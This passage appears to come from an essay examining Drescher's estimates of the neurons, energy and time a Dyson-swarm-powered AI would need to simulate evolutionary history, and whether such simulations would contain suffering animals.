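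The lifespan of under three hours looks too short, but this matters less than it seems because Drescher gets the same total by multiplying the neurons alive at any moment, about 10²⁵, by 500 million years. That neuron count corresponds to 10²² invertebrates, about 20 times as many as the soil censuses found. Marine animals might account for part of the difference. If they didn't, each run would take less computing, but a million runs would still equal 500 trillion years of the real biosphere, because the lower animal count would apply to both.

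The speed of the swarm is more doubtful. Drescher assumes that each operation uses a million times the Landauer limit, the minimum energy physically required to erase one bit of information. At room temperature, the Sun's whole output would then power only about 10⁴¹ operations per second, so a run would take about three months. The calculation also covers only neurons, leaving out the bodies, plants, microbes and weather that shaped how animals evolved.

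Drescher presents these numbers as the high end of a range. They show that an AI with a Dyson swarm might have the resources to run such simulations, but not that it would want to or that simulated animals would feel anything. An AI interested only in civilisations could simulate a few thousand minds in detail and model the rest of nature statistically. Its simulated forests would then contain hardly any animals capable of suffering.
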